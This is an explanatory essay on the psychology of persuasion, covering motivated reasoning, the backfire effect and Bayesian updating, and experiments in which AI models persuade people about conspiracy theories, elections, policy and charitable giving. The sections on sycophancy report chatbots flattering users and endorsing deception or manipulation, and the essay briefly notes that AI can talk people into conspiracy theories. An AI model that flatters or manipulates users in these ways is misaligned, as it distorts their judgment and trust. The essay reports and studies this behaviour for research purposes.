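A listener who wants to judge the arguments may be too distracted to do it. Counterarguing, which means thinking of objections to a persuasive message while hearing it, takes attention. Petty, Wells and Brock (1976) played students a recording in favour of higher tuition fees while the students kept track of Xs flashing on a screen. Some students heard weak arguments, which were easy to rebut, and others heard strong ones, which were hard to rebut. Greater distraction made students agree more with the weak arguments and less with the strong ones.

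Distraction affected the two recordings differently because much of the persuasion came from the students' own thoughts. If it had lowered their guard, it should have helped both. Suppose a weak message normally prompts six objections and two favourable thoughts, and a strong message the reverse. The balance is four against the weak message and four in favour of the strong one. If distraction halves both kinds of thought, the balance becomes two against and two in favour. The weak message gains because the listener loses more objections than favourable thoughts, and the strong message suffers because she loses more favourable thoughts than objections.

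Distraction made students worse at telling good arguments from bad, but it did not make them more gullible overall. Time pressure had the same effect on people judging headlines. Distraction should therefore help a persuader with a poor case and hurt one with a good case. Conversation might help listeners judge arguments by giving them a turn to speak, or it might use up the attention they need, because they have to follow the other side and compose a reply at the same time. People seem to argue back less against an AI than against a person.

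### Harder on other people's arguments than on one's own

People's standards for an argument also depend on whose it is. In *The selective laziness of reasoning*, Trouche and colleagues (2016) gave people short reasoning problems. For example, if a shop sells apples among other things, and none of the apples are organic, what can you say for certain about the shop's fruit? (Some of it is not organic.) Participants chose an answer and wrote down their reason. They then saw the problems again, each with an answer and argument supposedly from another participant, and decided whether to change their minds. On one problem, the researchers presented the participant's own earlier argument as someone else's, and a different answer as the participant's.

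Among participants who didn't notice the swap, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected the argument they had written a few minutes earlier. They did so more often when their answer was wrong than when it was right, so they weren't just being contrary. They could have spotted the mistake earlier, but they only looked for it once they thought the argument was someone else's.

People judge a persuader's arguments more strictly than their own, which mostly helps them when someone tries to persuade them. But they may be less strict if the persuader gets them to come up with the argument themselves. A skilled salesperson, for example, asks a customer what she would do with the extra space in a larger car and lets her talk herself into buying it. Trouche and colleagues did not test this tactic, but their results suggest that people are less critical of reasons they come up with themselves.

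Mercier and Sperber's theory would explain the pattern. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), they argue that reasoning evolved mainly for producing and evaluating arguments between people, rather than for helping individuals think better on their own. If listeners are as vigilant as Mercier and Sperber believe, giving reasons lets a speaker convince people who don't trust her, which benefits both sides. The speaker needs arguments for her own side, but perfecting them beforehand would waste effort because the listener will soon point out any flaws that matter. The listener needs to be demanding to avoid being misled. The theory therefore predicts that people will be one-sided and lazy when they produce arguments and more exacting when they evaluate someone else's. It also predicts that groups whose members disagree will reason better than people on their own, as they did on the card problem.

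One objection is that solitary reasoning is useful too. Someone who works out from tracks where an animal has gone, or from the colour of the ice whether it will hold her, gains a good deal without persuading anybody. Natural selection could have favoured reasoning for that as well, and experiments on students can't easily show which benefit came first. Mercier and Sperber can answer that if reasoning had evolved for solitary use, people should be less reluctant to check their own reasoning, but this flaw doesn't prove that reasoning evolved for something else.

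Belief bias more directly challenges the claim that people evaluate arguments well. Participants in the 1983 experiments were evaluating someone else's arguments, and they accepted at least two-thirds of the invalid ones when the conclusion was believable. A defender of the theory could say that vigilance is only worth the effort when an argument might change one's mind, and participants did pay much more attention to logic when they disbelieved the conclusion. This would save the theory, but the defender would have to concede that listeners are poorly protected against bad arguments for things they already find plausible.

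The theory usefully describes when argument works, whether or not it is right about evolution. One-sided arguments do little harm if the people on the other side can find the flaws in them. A listener facing a much better-informed persuader may not be able to find those flaws.

### Valid arguments with premises nobody can check

Logic tells a listener whether a conclusion follows from the premises. It doesn't tell her whether the premises are true. Suppose that a persuader wants a resident to support a lower speed limit, and argues as follows:

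1. The council should adopt any cheap measure that would cut pedestrian deaths here by at least a fifth.
2. A 20 mph limit is cheap, and it cut pedestrian deaths by 23% in a group of similar towns.
3. It would cut deaths here by as much as it did there.
4. So the council should adopt a 20 mph limit.

The argument is valid, so if the resident accepts the first three statements, she has to accept the fourth. She can assess the first by asking herself what she thinks councils are for. She may be able to say something about the third if she knows that her town has an unusual road layout or hardly any pedestrian deaths to prevent. But thinking harder won't tell her whether the 23% is right. That figure is invented for this example, and the argument would read the same if a careful study had produced it. The conclusion would still follow from the statements if the true figure were 3%.

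The attentive students in Missouri had the same problem. They were right to prefer data about several universities to a story about somebody's friend, but they were listening through headphones and couldn't check the data, so they had to take it on trust. Preferring statistics to anecdotes is a sound habit as long as the statistics are real, but it also means that made-up statistics work best on listeners who are paying attention.

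In principle, the resident could look the figure up. She would have to trace it to the original study, get a copy, confirm the number and see which towns the researchers compared. A reasonable guess is twenty minutes for someone who is used to this, if the figure has a traceable source. An AI can easily make a dozen such claims in one conversation, which would take her four hours to check at that rate. Even a five-minute search for each would take an hour. The persuasive conversations in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues lasted a median of 14 minutes.

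She could save time by checking a few claims at random. If three of the twelve are false and she checks three, which takes about an hour, she has a 62% chance of finding at least one false claim. If only one is false, the chance is 25%, and the argument may depend on that claim. It makes more sense to start with the premise that the conclusion can't do without. That premise is easy to find in the argument about speed limits, because there are only three premises and one of them contains the number. In a long conversation, the persuader chooses which claims to stress, and the listener has to work out which ones matter.

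## Does motivated reasoning protect people's beliefs?

Motivated reasoning means searching for and weighing evidence in ways that favour a conclusion one wants. It may lead a listener to reject an argument because she dislikes the conclusion, even if she can't check the persuader's figures. But most experiments suggest that people shift their beliefs towards unwelcome evidence, even though they tend to judge it harshly. Some of that harshness may come from what they already believe rather than what they want. These findings count against the common view that motivated reasoning makes political beliefs almost immovable, and against the claim, which journalists repeated for several years before most of these experiments, that correcting a false belief could strengthen it.

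### People need a justification

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. Kunda argued that people with directional goals try to build a case that would convince a neutral observer, and reach the conclusion they want only if they can find enough evidence to support it.

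People who want to believe something are biased in how they look for support for it. A student who wants to believe that she will do well at university remembers more of her past successes than of her failures. She may also work out a theory of why her personality suits academic work. The successes really happened and the theory is reasonable, so she feels that she has been objective. She doesn't notice that she also knows things that would support the opposite conclusion.

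On this account, motivated reasoning is a limited defence. It works best when the evidence is ambiguous and the listener knows enough to interpret it. Kunda expected people to accept conclusions they disliked when the arguments for them were strong.

Wanting to be accurate can weaken the bias. People who expect to justify their judgements to others usually think more carefully. In a simulated murder trial, people who knew before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their judgements gave less weight to whatever they had heard first. Telling people only after they had seen the evidence made no difference.

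Kunda was also answering critics from the 1970s, who had argued that experimenters could explain every supposed case of motivated reasoning without mentioning motives. People might draw flattering conclusions about themselves, the critics suggested, because their existing beliefs make those conclusions seem more likely. Researchers on political persuasion returned to this objection decades later.

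### Harsh judgements of unwelcome evidence

The classic experiment is Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*. They chose 48 Stanford students, half of them firm supporters of the death penalty and half firm opponents. Every student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it doesn't, along with criticisms of each. The students then rated how well the researchers had carried out each study, from −8 to 8. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, give the averages:

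| Study | Supporters' rating | Opponents' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Finds that the death penalty deters murder | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| Finds that it doesn't | −1.6 | −0.3 |

Supporters and opponents of the death penalty each thought the study that supported their view was the better one. Reading the same mixed evidence also seemed to make the two sides disagree more. When the researchers asked how their views had changed, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour and opponents 1.7 points further against.

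The ratings are convincing, but the evidence that the students' views moved apart is not. The researchers asked students how much their views had changed instead of measuring their attitudes before and after. Students who had just spent an hour criticising the other side's study might well say they felt surer than ever. The experiment also had no comparison group, because everyone read both studies.

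Guess and Coppock repeated the 1979 study online with closely matched materials. Among the 118 people who read one study from each side, they got almost the same results as in 1979. But they also randomly assigned other people to read two studies on the same side, or studies with no clear result, so they could measure each study's effect. People's beliefs moved towards the evidence they read. Each study against deterrence lowered conservatives' belief in it by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and each study in favour raised liberals' belief by about 0.3. Support for the death penalty itself changed less.

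Researchers who measured attitudes before and after presenting mixed evidence have rarely found that it moves people's views further apart. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), Kuhn and Lao called real polarisation an infrequent outcome and suggested that thinking about the topic might be enough to produce it.

In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) suspected that earlier experiments had used arguments too dull to provoke anyone, so they took theirs from groups such as the National Rifle Association and the NAACP. They ran two experiments, with 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University. In one task, students rated four arguments for and four against gun control or affirmative action. Taber and Lodge repeatedly instructed them to put their feelings aside.

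Students with strong views, and those who knew most about politics, still rated the arguments on their own side as stronger. They spent about four to seven seconds longer on each argument they disagreed with. In the second experiment, students also wrote down their thoughts, and nearly everything they wrote about the unwelcome arguments was critical, so they were using the extra time to argue against them. Edwards and Smith had found the same pattern of longer scrutiny and lower ratings in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (1996).

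In another task, the students could open eight of 16 hidden arguments and knew which group had written each one. The most knowledgeable students chose their own side's arguments 70–75% of the time. An opponent of gun control typically opened six arguments from the NRA or the Republican Party and two from the other side.

Taber and Lodge did measure attitudes before and after, and they found polarisation. Among students who rated arguments about affirmative action, the most knowledgeable ended up about 27% more extreme on average, while those with weak views did not become significantly more extreme. This is the best evidence that balanced arguments can push committed people apart. But the experiments had no control group that answered the questions twice without seeing the arguments, so it is hard to know how much of the change came from the arguments and how much from an hour spent thinking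 about politics. In the task where students chose which hidden arguments to read, they chose mostly one-sided material, and anybody would be expected to move towards it.

### The rise and fall of the backfire effect

A correction might leave people with more reasons for their original view than they had before, if they argue against it hard enough. Nyhan and Reifler (2010), in *When Corrections Fail*, called this the "backfire effect". In 2005 they asked 130 American students to read a mock news report of a speech in which President George W. Bush implied that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. For some students, the report also included a correction, which described an official finding that Iraq had no stockpiles and no active weapons programme. Among conservatives, 32% of those who read the report without the correction agreed that Iraq had the weapons before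 the invasion, compared with 64% of those who read it with the correction. Among the other students, the correction reduced agreement from 22% to 13%.

There were only 33 conservatives, so four or five people answering differently would have produced the whole increase. They also rated a complicated statement, that Iraq had had the weapons but Saddam Hussein had hidden or destroyed them just before American troops arrived. When Nyhan and Reifler ran a second version in 2006 with a simpler question, the correction made conservatives less likely to believe that Iraq had had the weapons.

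In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2019) looked for the effect on a much larger scale, testing corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people. They corrected claims by politicians of both parties, such as Donald Trump's claim that the true unemployment rate was over 30% and Hillary Clinton's claim that twice as many Americans worked in solar power as in oil. They found no correction that reliably backfired. An early version of the research, which Poynter (2016) reported, had found backfire on one of 36 issues. That issue was again Iraq's weapons, and the effect depended on the correction's wording.

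Nyhan has since revised his view. In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), he says that two of the five original experiments produced a backfire effect and that later work shows the effect is "extremely rare in practice". Corrections usually make people's beliefs somewhat more accurate.

False beliefs persist nonetheless. In a 2015 poll, 42% of Americans still said that US troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Nyhan thinks false beliefs last mainly because corrections wear off, politicians keep repeating the claims, and corrections seldom reach the people who need them. After Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 the figure had fallen back to its earlier level. In the weeks before the 2016 election, only 3% of people who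 read a debunked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check. If Nyhan is right, a persuader who can reach such people and hold their attention should be able to change their minds, at least for a while.

### Are people who reason well more biased?

Kunda's theory suggests that people with more skill and knowledge should be better at building a case for what they want to believe. Kahan, in *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, argues that motives can steer slow, careful analysis as well as gut reactions. The best-known evidence is an experiment with 1,111 American adults by Kahan, Peters and colleagues, *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017). Some participants saw these results from an invented trial of a skin cream:

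| Patients | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Didn't use it | 107 | 21 |

Of the patients who used the cream, 75% improved, against 84% of those who didn't, but the cream looks effective to anyone who notices only that 223 is the biggest number. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as results from cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns, and where crime had gone down or up. The researchers also swapped the column headings for half the participants, so that the right answer was sometimes that the ban worked and sometimes that it didn't.

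Numerate participants did better on the skin cream problem. On the gun ban problem, they did better mainly when the right answer suited their politics, so the most numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed more than the least numerate. Selective scrutiny, one of the explanations for belief bias in logic, would account for this, because numerate people are more likely to find the mistake once they look for it.

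The claim that numeracy makes people more biased hasn't held up well. In *Motivated Reasoning When Assessing the Effects of Refugee Intake* (2022), Lind, Erlandsson and colleagues gave 1,015 Swedish adults a similar problem about refugees and crime. Politics affected the answers by 18 to 20 percentage points, but more numerate people were less biased. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, representative American sample.

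Tappin, Pennycook and Rand's *Thinking Clearly about Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2020) describes a more basic problem with the original design. Researchers can randomly assign people to see evidence for or against a gun ban, but they can't randomly assign their politics. Conservatives and liberals may want different things to be true about gun bans, but they also start with different beliefs about them. Someone who has read several reports that gun bans fail has a good reason to double-check a table showing that they work, even if she doesn't care whether they do.

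In later experiments, the same three researchers adjusted for people's existing factual beliefs and found that political identity still affected how people judged the evidence. The effect was no larger among more sophisticated thinkers, who instead relied more on what they already believed. The questions about existing beliefs may not have measured them fully, so some of the apparent effect of identity might still come from those beliefs. Even so, the experiments suggest that motivated reasoning is real and that more sophisticated thinkers are no more prone to it.

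### Same evidence, different starting points

Probability theory gives a standard for how far evidence should move someone who has no preference. Suppose that two people read a study of whether a drug works. One reader thinks beforehand that there is a 20% chance that it does, and the other thinks 80%. The study's result is three times as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't, so its likelihood ratio is 3. By Bayes' rule, each reader should turn her probability into odds and multiply by 3:

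- The reader at 20% has odds of 1 to 4. They become 3 to 4, which is a probability of about 43%.
- The reader at 80% has odds of 4 to 1. They become 12 to 1, which is about 92%.

The first reader's estimate moved by 23 percentage points and the second's by 12. The first still thinks that the drug probably doesn't work, and the second is now nearly certain that it does, so someone who saw only their final answers might wrongly conclude that the first had refused to listen.

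The two readers may also disagree about how good the study is. Suppose both start out thinking that half of such studies are sound and always get the right answer, while the other half are worthless and are right only half the time, by luck. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of exactly 3. The reader who started at 20% should now think there is only a 29% chance that the study was sound, because she thought its result unlikely. The other reader should think 62%. They began with the same opinion of the study, neither wants the drug to work or to fail, and both have moved towards the result by the right amount, yet their ratings of the study now differ just as the Stanford students' did.

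Harsh ratings of unwelcome evidence are therefore not enough to show motivated reasoning. Researchers would need to find people giving evidence less weight because they dislike its conclusion. Imagine that the readers now see a second study, equally strong, which says that the drug doesn't work. Two even-handed readers should end up where they began. Two motivated readers would each take the welcome study at full strength but treat the unwelcome one as if its likelihood ratio were only 1.2 in that direction:

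| Reader | Start | After the study in favour | After both studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed doubter | 20% | 43% | 20% |
| Even-handed believer | 80% | 92% | 80% |
| Motivated doubter | 20% | 23% | 9% |
| Motivated believer | 80% | 92% | 91% |

The motivated readers' beliefs would move further apart after they saw the same balanced evidence, as the 1979 study claimed. A backfire effect would be more extreme, because the doubter would have to treat a study favouring the drug as evidence against it and lower their confidence in the drug below 20%.

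Political scientists have mostly found that persuasive information moves people on opposing sides of an issue in the same direction. *Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2019), a draft of a book published in 2022, argues that it also moves them by about the same amount. In one experiment, people read a newspaper article in which the Republican senator Rand Paul called for a 14.5% flat tax. Democrats and Republicans initially disagreed about the idea, but the article moved both groups towards it by between half a point and one point on a seven-point scale. The same happened with journalists, lawyers and political staff in Washington.

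Coppock estimates that an article or advert typically shifts opinion by about five percentage points, and that a third to a half of this effect remains after ten days. He also distinguishes being persuaded by an argument from liking the person who makes it. Someone whose uncle lectures her about immigration at Thanksgiving may be furious with him and insist that he didn't change her mind, but still end up slightly more worried about border security.

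His experiments are strong evidence against backfire but weaker evidence against motivated discounting. Suppose the doubtful reader had moved only 12 points, from 20% to 32%. Her change would match the other reader's, and the two would look parallel on a chart, but she would have treated a likelihood ratio of 3 as if it were about 1.9. Discounting is even harder to judge on attitude scales, because nobody can say how far a sound argument for a flat tax should move someone who thinks taxes should redistribute wealth.

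An argument can move people in both parties in the same direction without those people being good at judging arguments. Coppock describes Paul's article as lacking strong evidence, yet it moved readers in both parties toward its position, including people who work in politics. If motivated reasoning protected people well, the Democrats should have resisted a weak Republican argument.

### Arguing with believers in conspiracy theories

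Believers in conspiracy theories seem the least likely people to be persuaded by evidence. Many feel strongly about the subject and know the details better than the people who argue with them, and they can dismiss an official denial as part of the plot. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested whether believers would respond to evidence against their own reasons for believing.

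The researchers asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. The AI model GPT-4 Turbo turned each description into a short statement, and participants rated how strongly they believed it from 0 to 100. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with the model. It tried to talk some participants out of the theory and discussed something unrelated with the comparison group, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Afterwards everyone rated the statement again.

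The conversations reduced belief by an average of about 20% of its starting level, so a person who began at 80 would typically have ended at about 64, still more convinced than not. About a quarter of participants fell below the midpoint of the scale. The effect was no smaller two months later. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effect on policy attitudes mostly faded, perhaps because they waited longer before asking again, or because Costello and colleagues were trying to change a belief, which facts can settle more easily than an attitude.

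The results are hard to reconcile with the idea that evidence can't persuade people who have a motive to believe something. In a follow-up preprint, *Just the Facts* (2025), the same team varied the model's instructions and found that the conversations did little to change beliefs when the model couldn't use factual counter-evidence. Participants may have seemed stubborn in the past because nobody had answered their particular reasons. Someone reading an ordinary fact-check gets a general case and can't ask about the one photograph that convinced her.

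But the experiment is weaker evidence of whether people can tell good arguments from bad. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. The conversations also didn't reduce belief in conspiracies that had really happened, such as the CIA's MKUltra experiments. But it was mostly the model that distinguished true theories from false ones, and the participants mostly changed their beliefs in the direction it argued. Researchers have since shown that an AI can also talk people into conspiracy theories.

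Some participants may also have been less committed than the word "believer" suggests. They had agreed to discuss their views in a paid study, and people who think every institution is lying to them may not sign up for university surveys. Participants who rated the theory as important to how they see the world also changed their views, but less than others did.

### When the message is welcome

A motive that makes people examine unwelcome arguments should make them careless with welcome ones. Chatbots are a good test of this because many tend to agree with their users and praise them, which researchers call sycophancy.

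Cheng, Lee and colleagues first released *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* as a preprint in 2025. They gave 11 AI models requests for personal advice and compared the answers with human ones. The models endorsed what users had done about 50% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating somebody. The preprint also reports two experiments with 1,604 people in all. In one, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. After talking to the flattering version, people were surer that they had been in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were keener to use it again.

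The experiments show that welcome messages persuade people easily, but not that they do so more easily than unwelcome ones. Rathje, Ye and colleagues came closer to testing this in a preprint, *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (2025), with three experiments on 3,285 people. Some participants discussed a political issue with a chatbot that agreed with them, and others with one that challenged them. The agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while the challenging one made them more moderate and less certain, so the unwelcome arguments were persuasive too. But participants thought the challenging chatbot was highly biased and the agreeable one was not, although the agreeable one had given them a one-sided selection of facts. When they could choose, they preferred the agreeable chatbot.

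People's wishes therefore seem to affect whom they trust and choose to listen to more clearly than they affect how much an argument changes their minds. Similarly, the Stony Brook students opened the arguments from their own side and criticised the others.

Flattery can mislead people even when they have no motive to believe it. Suppose someone is 60% sure that she was right in a quarrel with her sister, and she asks a frank friend. The friend would take her side 90% of the time if she was right and 30% of the time if she was wrong, so the friend's support has a likelihood ratio of 3 and should raise her confidence to 82%. A chatbot that always takes the user's side is as likely to agree with her when she is wrong as when she is right, so its support has a likelihood ratio of 1 and she should stay at 60%. If she treats the chatbot like the friend, she will reason sensibly from a mistaken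 view of the chatbot and end up at 82%. If she asks it three times and counts each answer as new evidence, she will reach 98%.

Batista and Griffiths made a similar argument in a 2026 preprint, *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, and tested it with 557 people. Participants tried to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers with help from an AI, and had no reason to want any particular answer. When the AI gave examples that fitted their current guess, they grew more confident but rarely found the rule. They found it about five times as often when the examples were drawn at random from all the sets the rule allowed. The agreeable AI didn't need to say anything false, since every example it gave could fit the hidden rule.

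## Do machines persuade better than people?

In text conversations with strangers, recent AI systems have changed people's views more than champion debaters and professional fundraisers did. Most of the evidence comes from experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, who compared AI with people who had strong incentives to win. Earlier systems were about as persuasive as ordinary human writers. The newer systems' lead shrinks with time, because most of the effect of a single conversation wears off within months.

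### From single messages to live debates

AI was not more persuasive than people at first. In a 2023 meta-analysis, Huang and Wang found that AI and human communicators were about equally persuasive on average. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier studies in which the language model GPT-3 wrote political arguments about as persuasive as those of paid online workers. It also mentions a 2021 debating system that did well in competitive debates but did not match human experts. In most of the GPT-3 studies, people read a finished text, so they couldn't raise objections for the model to answer.

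Salvi and colleagues tested live debate instead. Their March 2024 working paper, which preceded the 2025 journal version, covers 820 Americans. Each participant debated a question such as whether the penny should stay in circulation. Participants were randomly assigned a side to argue and an opponent, either another participant or the AI model GPT-4. They had four minutes to make their case, three to respond to their opponent and three to conclude. In some debates, one side received a short profile of the other, listing gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

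When GPT-4 had the profile, debating it rather than a person raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent's side by 81.7%. If a third of those who debated a person ended up above a certain point on the agreement scale (odds of 1 to 2), raising those odds by 81.7% would put about 48% above it. Without the profile, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.3%, which could easily have been chance. Human debaters did no better with a profile than without one.

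This is weak evidence that AI beats people in general. The study had only about 150 debates of most kinds, and the true figure for GPT-4 with a profile could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 161%. The human opponents were online workers who had no time to prepare and earned £2.50 for the session. They might have argued better with a stronger incentive.

### Changing voters' preferences

In December 2025, *Nature* published experiments by Lin and colleagues on three national elections. An AI model exchanged messages with each participant and argued for one of two candidates, such as Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre in Canada. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the model was told to stay respectful and factual and to adapt its arguments to the person's stated preferences. The table shows how far it moved people who favoured the other candidate, on a scale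 from 0 to 100.

| Election | Participants | Shift towards the AI's candidate |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 3.9 points towards Harris, about 2 towards Trump |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | About 10 points |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | About 10 points |

AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) puts the shift towards Trump at 1.51 points, while Polskie Radio attributes a figure of 2.3 to Czarnek, one of the researchers. Across all the American participants, including those who already supported the AI's candidate, the average effect was two to three points. In another experiment, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shift was more than 10 points.

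In an AFP report carried by Vanguard, David Rand, a senior author, said that about one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland also changed how they intended to vote, as did about one in 25 in the United States. He added that these were intentions, not votes. The effects may have been smaller in the United States because Americans had already heard so much about Trump and Harris, but the experiments didn't test that explanation.

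These experiments show that AI can persuade voters, but they don't show that it does so better than people, because they didn't test people at the same task. According to AIhub, the effect on American voters was roughly four times that of television adverts in earlier elections. But an advert is short and can't answer a viewer's questions. A well-informed volunteer who spent as long talking to each voter might also have been more persuasive than an advert.

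Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. The effect therefore didn't depend on people mistaking a chatbot for a neutral source or another voter.

### Contests against skilled people

Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI persuaders with human ones, which the election experiments had not done. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran three experiments on political attitudes and one on charitable giving, with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the attitude experiments, the persuaders argued for one of ten stances on British policy. The AI persuaders were six models, including ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to persuade by providing information.

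The researchers tried to give the human side every advantage:

- **Random laypeople** came from a sample chosen to resemble the British population. They received no preparation, and the best tenth earned a £10 bonus.
- **Tournament winners** were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 online workers who had competed over three weeks to change strangers' views.
- **Elite debaters** had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions. They also chose the ten policy stances, by vote, so that everyone argued for positions that debaters expected to be able to defend well.
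- **Professional canvassers** worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.
- **Coached debaters** were 43 of the elite debaters, who returned after studying the AI that had beaten them.

Every group except the random laypeople competed for prizes of £1,000, £750, £500 and £250. The tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, equal to £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the AI. Before coaching, the debaters' bonus averaged about £8.50 per conversation.

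The next table gives the results for the four groups without coaching. The effects are again relative to a neutral chat.

| Persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours' practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours' paid research, 1.5 hours' practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
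| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Skill clearly mattered, since the debaters were nearly twice as persuasive as random laypeople. But the AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points, while the debaters beat the laypeople by only 3.6. Despite their long experience, the canvassers were no more persuasive than the tournament winners, perhaps because typing to strangers differs from talking to them.

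The AI also led on each of the ten policy stances, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. The human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and the AI's lead over them was 6.0 points, so the humans did not lose merely because they chose to compete on information. In the first two experiments, people who talked to an AI were somewhat less likely to drop out, but the AI still led after the researchers accounted for the missing answers.

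An average could hide a few people who were as persuasive as the AI. To look for them, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 lay persuaders and debaters, with two estimates for those who returned after coaching. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI in the same experiments.

Each individual estimate is based on only about 13 conversations on average, so someone who happened to meet open-minded people would look unusually persuasive. To allow for luck, the researchers used the standard method of pulling each estimate towards the average for the person's group, but this also makes outstanding people look more ordinary. Without this adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were above the AI's by a margin that would normally count as statistically significant. If everyone had been exactly as good as the AI, about 16 would be expected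 by chance. A rare human who could beat the AI may still exist, but the experiments give no sign of one.

The AI also won over 48% of the people who initially opposed the stance, compared with 24–34% for the different groups of human persuaders. The researchers estimated its overall lead in converting opponents at 16.5 percentage points.

### Coaching the debaters

Chess players have improved by studying programs that beat them, so the debaters might have learned from the AI in the same way. The 43 who returned spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could talk to the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person. They could also pick any point in those conversations and see what the AI would have written there. By the time they tried again, they had done about 16 hours of paid preparation and seven hours of practice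 in total.

Coaching made their messages 19% longer and increased the number of fact-checkable claims (statements specific enough to look up) by 54%. But their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 percentage point, with a plausible range from a loss of 0.5 to a gain of 2.5. It is therefore unclear whether coaching helped slightly or not at all.

After coaching, the debaters' effect was 9.7 points, the highest of any human group. They were 4.1 points behind the AI in the same experiment, compared with 6.0 before coaching. (The 4.6 in the table is their gap from the AI's average across all three attitude experiments.) They matched the AI only when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person.

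Eight hours of training is short for people who had practised the skill for nine years on average, so a longer course might achieve more. The chat software may have held them back too. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to stop anyone from using AI-written text, and persuaders couldn't start typing until the other person had replied. A real campaign worker could save time by pasting in a prepared paragraph, but she would still need one that suited what the voter had just said.

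### Persuading people to give money

In the donation experiment, the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, competed against 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The AI had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve. After a conversation that typically lasted ten minutes, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence on average and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded more people to donate, and those who did gave more. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on every quality the researchers asked about, including its effect on their emotions and how well it explained the charity's impact. But people who feel convinced may rate everything highly, so the ratings are weak evidence of what convinced them.

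The AI's lead of 14.7 pence is fairly secure, with a plausible range of 11.3 to 18.1. The claim that it was "more than 3x more effective" is less secure, because the canvassers' own effect could have been from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, and the ratio changes a great deal across that range. The donors were also giving money they had just received from the researchers. Canvassers usually ask people for their own money, often as a monthly payment, and someone may give 50 pence of a bonus much more readily than £10 a month.

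### What was left after several months

About two-thirds of the people from the attitude experiments answered again in the follow-up of September 2026. Most of the AI's effect had worn off by then, as noted earlier, and so had most of the human persuaders'. These are the effects for the conversations that the follow-up covered:

| Persuader | Effect straight afterwards (pp) | Effect at follow-up (pp) |
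|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| People | 7.3 | 0.4 |

The AI's remaining effect was small but probably real, while the human effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI still led, but by only 1.5 points. When the researchers gave people a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after the experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations.

Hackenburg and colleagues did not preregister the follow-up. Preregistration means publishing a study plan in advance, which stops researchers from trying several analyses and reporting the most striking one. But the team reused the statistical models they had registered for the main experiments, which left them less room to choose among analyses. People who had talked to an AI were also as likely to return for the follow-up as those who had talked to a person.

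The AI's arguments don't seem to have worn off faster than people's. The AI kept about 14% of its effect and the human persuaders kept 5%, although both figures are too uncertain to show that the AI's effect lasts longer. According to Petty and Cacioppo's model, views formed without much thought should fade sooner, so the AI's effect might have faded faster if the AI had persuaded people by overwhelming them with text they barely considered.

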